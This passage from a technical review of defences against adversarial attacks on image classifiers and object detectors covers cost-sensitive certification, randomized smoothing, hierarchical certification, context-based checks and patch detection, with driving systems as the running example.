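The gains were larger on smaller datasets. With PGD examples, group accuracy under the exhaustive attack rose from 72.0% to 79.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 42.2% to 52.3% on the 25-label subset of CIFAR-100. These gains are too large to be due to chance, but they may be due to differences in network size. On CIFAR-10 the single network was a ResNet34, while the split design used the smaller ResNet10. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a single ResNet10 trained on PGD examples scored 77.4%, about two points below the split design. The paper has no such comparison for the 25-label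 subset.

Without adversarial training, the split design offers almost no protection. Its group accuracy was 3.3% under the exhaustive attack and 0% when the attack targeted only the group network.

Ma and colleagues also tried two simpler defences on single networks. Both raised group accuracy under untargeted PGD but lowered it under the exhaustive attack, so a defender who tested only with ordinary attacks would have chosen the worse network each time. The first defence trained the network on images attacked towards random labels outside the group. On CIFAR-100, it raised group accuracy from 37.8% to 41.3% under 20 steps of untargeted PGD, but lowered it from 24.6% to 22.1% under the exhaustive attack. The second added a cross-entropy term for the group to the training loss. On CIFAR-10, it raised group accuracy from 84.1% to 87.4% under untargeted PGD, but lowered it from 77.4% to 22.3%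 under the exhaustive attack.

### Putting a price on each mistake

Defending a classifier against every wrong label has proved difficult. Muthukumar and colleagues note that progress on RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, has levelled off in recent years. In their 2025 test on ImageNet, the best of six such classifiers kept only 25% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 16/255. A defender may do better by protecting against fewer kinds of mistakes.

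*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) lets the defender specify how much each mistake matters with a cost matrix. Each entry $C_{yk}$ is the harm done when an attack turns true label $y$ into output $k$, and is zero if the defender doesn't mind that mistake. For example, a defender might set the entry for confusing a car with a truck to zero, and make the entry for missing a person five times as large as the entry for detecting one who isn't there.

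| True label | Output car | Output truck | Output person |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| truck | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| person | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Like a graded severity score, the matrix can penalise mistaking class A for class B more or less heavily than mistaking B for A. A defender using it for a driving system's detector would also need a column for "no detection", which may be the most harmful outcome.

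The method relies on a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change within the limit can produce a given mistake. For each wrong label $k$, it computes a lower bound $J_k$ on how far the true label's logit stays ahead of label $k$'s under any allowed change. If $J_k$ is positive, no attack within the limit can make the classifier output $k$. The exact worst case is too hard to compute for a network of useful size, so the method replaces the network's nonlinear steps with looser linear bounds. The resulting $J_k$ is valid but conservative, so a negative value doesn't prove that an attack exists.

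Training adds a penalty for each image to the usual loss on clean images:

$$\log\left(1 + \sum_{k} C_{yk}\, e^{-J_k}\right)$$

A label with zero cost drops out of the sum. The next table applies the penalty to three invented images.

| Image | Bounds $J_k$ | Cost of possible mistakes | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | truck −0.5, person 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| truck | car −0.3, person −0.1 | 2 | 1.17 |
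| person | car −0.2, truck 0.4 | 10 | 2.99 |

An ordinary certificate would fail on all three images, because each has at least one negative bound. The car passes under the cost matrix, since its only negative bound is for "truck". The average cost is 12/3, or 4, and most of it comes from the person who might be classified as a car. Training therefore mostly penalises that error, and it does not penalise confusing cars with trucks.

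A matrix with zeros within each group and ones everywhere else reproduces the group-level test. Zhang and Evans tried this on CIFAR-10 with animals and vehicles as the groups, penalizing mistakes in only one direction at a time. Their baseline was a network trained with the same kind of certificate against every mistake.

| Costly mistakes | Images without a guarantee, baseline | Images without a guarantee, cost-sensitive | Clean error, baseline | Clean error, cost-sensitive |
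|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal to vehicle | 16.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% | 26.7% |
| vehicle to animal | 12.1% | 8.0% | 31.8% | 27.6% |

The cost-sensitive networks had fewer images without a guarantee against the serious mistakes than the baseline did. They also made fewer errors on clean images, probably because training against every mistake had reduced the baseline's accuracy.

In another test, turning a vehicle into an animal had a cost of 10, and turning it into another vehicle had a cost of 1. The average cost fell from 4.18 to 3.10. A vehicle with no guarantees would score 63 (six animals at 10 each and three other vehicles at 1 each), so both networks already had guarantees against most of the vehicle-to-animal mistakes.

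These results cover very small changes of at most 2/255, a quarter of the limit that Ma's group used. Zhang and Evans say that their method works only on toy models and against simple attacks. They also made up their cost matrices, because neither of their datasets comes with real costs.

### Certificates for larger networks

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended cost-sensitive certificates to larger networks, in work that appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and outputs the most frequent label. A small change to the image can shift the shares of these votes only so far. If the winning label has share $p_A$ and the runner-up has share $p_B$, the output can't change as long as the total (Euclidean) change to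 the image stays below

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The cost-sensitive version replaces the runner-up with the most frequent label that carries a cost.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the votes for an image of a car are 60% car, 35% truck, 4% person and 1% cake. The ordinary radius is 0.16, with $p_B$ equal to truck's share of 0.35. If only person and cake count as harmful errors, $p_B$ falls to 0.04 and the radius rises to 0.50. The classifier is the same, but the guarantee against a harmful error now covers a change about three times as large. In practice the vote shares are estimated from a limited number of noisy copies, so the method includes a margin for sampling error.

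Xin's group also designed a training method that enlarges the radius for costly mistakes. The next table compares how often the guarantee covered a change of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 for their method, the best of four methods that ignore costs, and the best of three that simply give more weight to images with costly mistakes.

| Costly mistakes | Best method that ignores costs | Best method with extra weight | Method by Xin's group |
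|---|---|---|---|
| One label to any other | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| One label to several others | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| One label to one other | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |

The middle row is the closest to a group-level test for one true label. Most of the gain in that row comes from taking costs into account at all, and the new training method adds another five points. The new method's overall accuracy on clean images was about 67%, slightly higher than that of the methods that ignore costs.

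Xin and colleagues compared their method with the earlier one by Zhang and Evans, using a smaller change of 0.25 and a single type of harmful mistake. The guarantees held for similar shares of images (93.5% and 92.4%), but overall accuracy was 80.9% with the new method and 61.2% with the old one.

They also tested photographs of skin lesions, where calling a malignant lesion benign was penalised ten times as heavily as the reverse. The guarantee covered 34.4% of the heavily penalised cases, compared with 21.7% for the best alternative. This penalty reflects a real danger, unlike those used on CIFAR-10. However, the classifier recognised only 41.3% of malignant lesions before any attack.

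### Falling back to a coarser label

Sometimes no fine label wins enough votes for a guarantee, even though the group is almost certain. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) addresses this problem for models that label every pixel. An earlier method, SegCertify, abstains on a pixel when it can't guarantee the fine label. The newer method finds these unstable pixels and tries to guarantee a broader label from a fixed hierarchy instead.

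Suppose a classifier runs on noisy copies of an image and labels one pixel as car in 45% of them, truck in 40% and road in 15%. If certifying a label requires more than half the votes, neither car nor truck qualifies. Merged into "vehicle", they have 85%, so the system can certify that label without deciding between car and truck. A suppression attack on that pixel would then have to change the image by more than the certified limit to succeed.

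Merging also helps when the fine label does have a guarantee. In the earlier example, car and truck together have 95% of the votes. If person and cake are each in a separate group, the runner-up is person with 4%. The same formula then gives a certified radius of 0.85 for "vehicle", compared with 0.16 for "car" alone.

*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* reports a significantly lower abstention rate than SegCertify. However, a broader label is useful only if a car's planner can act on it. "Vehicle" is probably enough to make the car brake, but with the Cityscapes groups, a pixel that could be road or sidewalk would become "flat", which doesn't tell the planner where to steer.

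Certificates of this kind also don't protect against patches. A patch that alters 1,000 pixels by half the brightness range in each of three colours makes a Euclidean change of about 27, while the guarantees in the CIFAR-10 tests covered changes of up to 0.25 or 0.5. A screen on the back of a car would also far exceed these limits.

### Checking whether a label fits the scene

A different defence leaves the detector alone and looks for labels that seem out of place. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built such a check for Faster R-CNN, the detector that first proposes regions and then labels them. The check works in four steps:

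1. It links every proposed region to all the others and to the scene as a whole.
2. A network learns how these surroundings should influence each region, including which objects occur together and their usual positions and relative sizes.
3. The check combines this information with the region's own appearance in a context profile.
4. A separate network for each label, called an auto-encoder, compresses the profile and tries to rebuild it.

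Each auto-encoder learns only from normal profiles of its own label, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. If the detector mislabels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the auto-encoder for speed-limit signs receives a profile that includes a crossing and a street nameplate. It rebuilds this profile with a large error, so the check flags the region.

*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), from the same research group, describes a check meant to work with any detector, using only the detector's output. The check divides the image into a grid and turns each detected object into a "word" made of its label and its grid cell, so the scene becomes a sentence. A version of the language model BERT learns from ordinary scenes to predict a hidden word from the others. During use, the check hides each object in turn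 and compares the model's prediction with the detector's label. If they disagree too much, it flags the image.

Both studies tested attacks that mislabel an object, hide one or make one appear, on PASCAL VOC and COCO images. They measured detection by ROC-AUC, the probability that the check gives a random attacked example a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect check scores 1. In most cases, the check by Li and colleagues scored over 0.95 and the later one by Yin and colleagues scored over 0.72. Yin and colleagues report that their check is only 5% behind the earlier one. The gap between 0.95 and 0.72 is larger than that, but these figures are minimums, not averages.

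A check with a high ROC-AUC can still miss many attacks, because a driving system can't tolerate frequent false alarms and the check's threshold must be strict enough to keep them rare. At 20 frames per second, a check that wrongly flags 1% of clean frames would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. The next table gives estimates of how many attacks each check would catch, assuming that the suspicion scores for clean and attacked examples follow bell curves of equal width.

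| ROC-AUC | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | Attacks caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 85% |
| 0.72 | 7% | 32% |

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, and a system could wait for several suspicious frames before reacting. Still, a check with a score of 0.72 would hardly be reliable enough to trigger emergency braking on its own.

### The trade between harm and being noticed

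On a motorway, a context check is less likely to flag a car mislabelled as a truck than one mislabelled as a cake, because trucks are normal there. A suppression objective rules out the labels that would fit the scene best, so it may cause a more harmful error but make the attack easier to detect. This follows from how the checks work, but the detection rates above don't test it because they don't separate related wrong labels from unrelated ones.

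The trade isn't exact, because related labels don't always fit the same scenes. Many groupings would treat stop signs and speed-limit signs as related because both are traffic signs, but both papers use a swap between them to explain their checks. A context check can therefore catch some dangerous errors within a group, which the group-level test would count as failed attacks.

An attacker can also look for an unrelated label that fits the scene. "Person" and "traffic light", two of the labels that Hoory's group saw most often on their car, describe things that are common on any street. This table lists the options for a car parked in the lane ahead. The last column applies if a camera is the only sensor.

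| Detector's output | Fits a street scene | Fits the size and place of the car | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | yes | yes | brakes |
| Person | yes | place but not shape | brakes |
| Traffic light | yes | no | may not brake |
| Cake | no | no | brakes if the system keeps it as an unknown object |
| No detection | no label to check | no label to check | none |

"Person" would probably get past a check based only on which objects occur together, but it is also the wrong label most likely to make a vehicle stop. "Traffic light" may suit an attacker better, since it belongs on a street and gives the planner less reason to brake. But traffic lights don't stand in the middle of a lane at bumper height, and the check by Li's group has some chance of detecting this because it uses relative position and size. The check by Yin's group records only the grid cell that contains the centre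 of the box, so it can't detect that a "person" is as wide as a car.

An attacker who aims for one plausible label is running a targeted attack, which usually needs a larger change to the image. If the attack is limited to a patch of fixed size, it may succeed less often.

A missed car is harder for these checks to catch because they have no label to check. A check that uses only the detector's output must detect a missing object from the objects that remain, and an empty stretch of road looks normal. Li and colleagues address this by training an extra auto-encoder for background, so their check can still examine a proposed region that the detector has classified as empty. This check depends on the detector's design, and Yin and colleagues point out that it can't run on one-stage detectors such as YOLO, the type fooled by the screens on the parked car.

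An attacker who knows about a context check can also attack it. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the detector's weights and training data, but not that the attacker knows about the check. *ADC* (2021) presents attacks that are designed to evade context checks in object detectors. The attack on multi-label classifiers that followed a hierarchy of labels used a similar idea to keep the predicted labels from contradicting each other.

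If a check flags a car labelled "cake" as implausible, discarding the whole detection would remove the only sign of the car from the camera's output. A safer response is to reject the label but keep the box as an unknown obstacle, then look for confirmation from lidar or radar if the vehicle has them.

### Looking for the patch itself

A defender can also ignore the labels and search the image for the patch. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tested this on drone photographs of buses, cars, trucks and vans. He trained 24 patches to fool a vehicle detector and pasted them digitally onto the vehicles. He then trained a second detector to find patches, using ten of the 24 as examples.

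The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The vehicle detector scored 0.55 on average without patches and 0.38 with them. But the patch detector scored 0.68, so the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles they were supposed to hide. Only four of the 24 patches kept both scores below the original 0.55.

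In Van Etten's tests, larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to find. The suppression objective may involve a similar trade-off, because pushing a car past "truck" and "bus" may take a larger or stronger patch than pushing it out of "car" alone. The more harmful label would then require a more visible pattern. Van Etten didn't test this. Most of his patches were designed to hide vehicles, and for the few designed to change the label, classifying a car as "truck" would have counted as a success.

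The patch detector also worked on most patches that it hadn't seen in training, but it almost completely missed two black-and-white ones, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. These two were the most effective camouflage overall because they also lowered the vehicle detector's score. Van Etten attributes the failure mainly to their lack of colour, which set them apart from the training patches. That may not be the whole explanation, since two of the ten training patches have "gray" in their names, and the patch detector easily found several other "gray" patches. An attacker who can run a patch detector could search for patterns that it misses, and a defender would then have to add those patterns to the training set.
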